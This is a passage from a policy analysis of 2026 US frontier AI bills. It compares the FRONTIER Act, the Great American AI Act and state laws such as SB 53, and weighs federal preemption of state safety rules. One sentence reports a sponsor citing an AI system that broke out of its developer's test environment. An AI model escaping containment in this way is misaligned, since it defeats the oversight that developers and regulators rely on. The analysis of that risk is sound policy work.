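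People who favour starting small can cite the Great American AI Act, which took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53, according to Bullock, who says the state laws were always meant as a foundation for later efforts. They can also cite the audit duty in the Illinois bill. The summer's incidents can't explain that duty, because legislators passed the bill in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

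SB 53, which gives nobody the power to block a model, had much less influence on the strongest federal clauses. Representative Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had motivated her to support the Great American AI Act. When the FRONTIER Act followed in July, Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By October, Hashim thought the summer's incidents and employees' warnings had changed the politics enough to justify stronger bills. The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of Congress from January.

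The most likely explanation is that SB 53 supplied wording on publication and reporting, while alarm about capable models won support for powers to stop them. This history is evidence against the fear that legislators who pass a weak law will consider the job finished. It doesn't prove that a weak law had to come first, because a vetoed bill can also supply ideas, and Illinois's audit duty has more in common with SB 1047 than with anything in SB 53.

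### False assurance and lost momentum

A weak law may lead people to think that someone has checked a model when nobody has. Strong laws can mislead people in the same way. Governor Newsom warned that SB 1047 could create "a false sense of security", though it would have required far more than the law he later signed.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Public attention faded after Germany's Summer Smog Act. Concern about AI instead rose after SB 53, but the incidents of 2026 would have attracted attention under any law.

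The risk that a weak law will delay a stronger one is easier to document, at least in Congress. The "least burdensome" requirement that helped defeat the asbestos ban had been in the Toxic Substances Control Act since 1976, and Congress didn't remove it until 2016. A weak AI law could last just as long, and forty years is far too long to wait for an amendment on frontier AI. State legislatures have been quicker, which is one reason it matters so much whether a federal law stops them from legislating.

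### How a weak federal duty can lower the total

When federal and state duties both apply, a company usually has to meet the stricter one. Preemption removes the state duty, even if the federal one requires less.

Suppose Congress passed a law in 2028 whose only requirements were that large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days.

| What a large developer must do | If state laws stay | If the federal law replaces them |
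|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes |
| Follow it | Yes | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Hire an auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Obey stricter state laws passed later | Yes | No |

If the state laws stayed, this federal law would add almost nothing except another enforcer. Federal laws often help by covering people in states without their own rules, but that benefit is small here because frontier developers do business in California, New York and Illinois, so they must already obey the strictest state law. For the same reason, overriding one state's audit duty would remove it for nearly the whole industry.

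A strong federal law can increase developers' overall obligations even if it preempts state laws. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident even if no one were injured, and fines would grow with each day of a violation. The new Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Developers would have to do more under that bill than under the state laws of 2026, but states would lose the chance to go further in 2028 or 2030.

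### What each federal text would displace

| Text | What states could no longer do | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | General laws and rules on "post-deployment activities" |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Impose their own duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | General laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protection of minors, and rules on their own purchases |
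| Anthropic's October draft | Enforce frontier AI laws, or suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Child safety and some other laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Nothing that goes further than the federal law | Stronger state laws |

The June draft was the broadest. It would probably override California's and Illinois's safety laws, because its definition of "development" includes evaluating a model before release and deciding whether it is safe enough, which those laws regulate. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also says the draft could displace all three state frontier laws, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override California's and Illinois's.

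Bullock expected it to reach well beyond those three. No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so a court would have to interpret them, and it might look at a law's effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. Federal law stopped states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban functioned as such a rule.

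A state law on children's chatbots could fail for a similar reason if complying with it required companies to train their models differently. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause, and the sponsors narrowed it. The July clause covers only three subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although it also says the clause stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which might suggest that existing laws would survive. The narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge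 Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

The sponsors also dropped the three-year limit on preemption, so it would be permanent unless Congress changed the law. It would start immediately, but the market for licensed verifiers would take years to build. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raised both objections in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The delay matters less than it sounds for existing law, because the bill also includes an annual compliance audit that resembles Illinois's and doesn't depend on licensing. The main drawback would be that states couldn't require better audits in the meantime. If a court struck down the federal duties, for instance on free speech grounds, the July text wouldn't automatically restore the states' powers.

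Anthropic's draft preempts much the same state laws as the July bill, according to Hashim, but offers less in return. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute, said that anyone who preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Anthropic has promised to revise the preemption wording, which could save state laws the company never meant to displace, but that change alone wouldn't let Commerce raise the standard.

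Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, as the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." The revised bill may add less protection than its rivals because it has no binding safety standards, but it would preserve more state protections than the previous version.

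### A single standard or a minimum?

Supporters of a single national standard worry about contradictory state laws. King argues that duplicate reports waste effort and that conflicting requirements could force a company to build separate products for different states, or stop it from operating at all. In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Democrats have also made this case, including Representative Scott Peters, who praised the July bill for uniform safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork."

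The argument is strong in principle, since a developer can't train a different frontier model for every state. It fits the laws passed so far less well, because California, New York and Illinois have almost the same transparency rules, and a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Conflict would be more likely if one state required something that another forbade.

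Rep. Lori Trahan's office defended the June draft as a way to spread good state rules. It said the draft would turn the best state laws into a federal standard for three years, while states kept full power over how people deploy and use AI. The office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) compared this arrangement to the Clean Air Act, because state and federal officials would enforce it together. But the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits for factories and power plants. Under the June draft, a state could have helped enforce the federal rules on AI development but not gone beyond them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

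Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative" as written. Its preemption would have displaced popular child safety laws without replacing them, and could have kept 2026 rules in place after newer models had made them outdated. Bullock did think it would be "a very reasonable compromise" to preempt state rules on frontier audits, transparency and incident reports if robust federal rules on the same subjects replaced them.

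On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals asked the Senate for more than that. In a letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argue that companies can't be trusted to write their own safety rules and that the government should set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also call for compulsory, independent evaluation of models before companies use them internally or release them. On preemption, they write that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." The signatories include Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, Public Knowledge and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

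OpenAI's proposal is close to the bargain that the letter rejects. Under what the company calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common parts of the state laws and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that preemption could take effect years before the federal evaluations work, leaving neither state nor federal rules in the meantime. A drafter could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal duty takes effect. An end date for preemption would also help, because Congress would have to decide whether the federal rules were still good enough.

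Leaving out preemption protects state laws better, but it may lose votes. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that preempted state AI laws. His name isn't on the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Jung expects any preemption to need votes from both parties. If Republicans won't support a federal law without preemption, Democrats will have to decide how much federal power would make up for the state laws they would lose.
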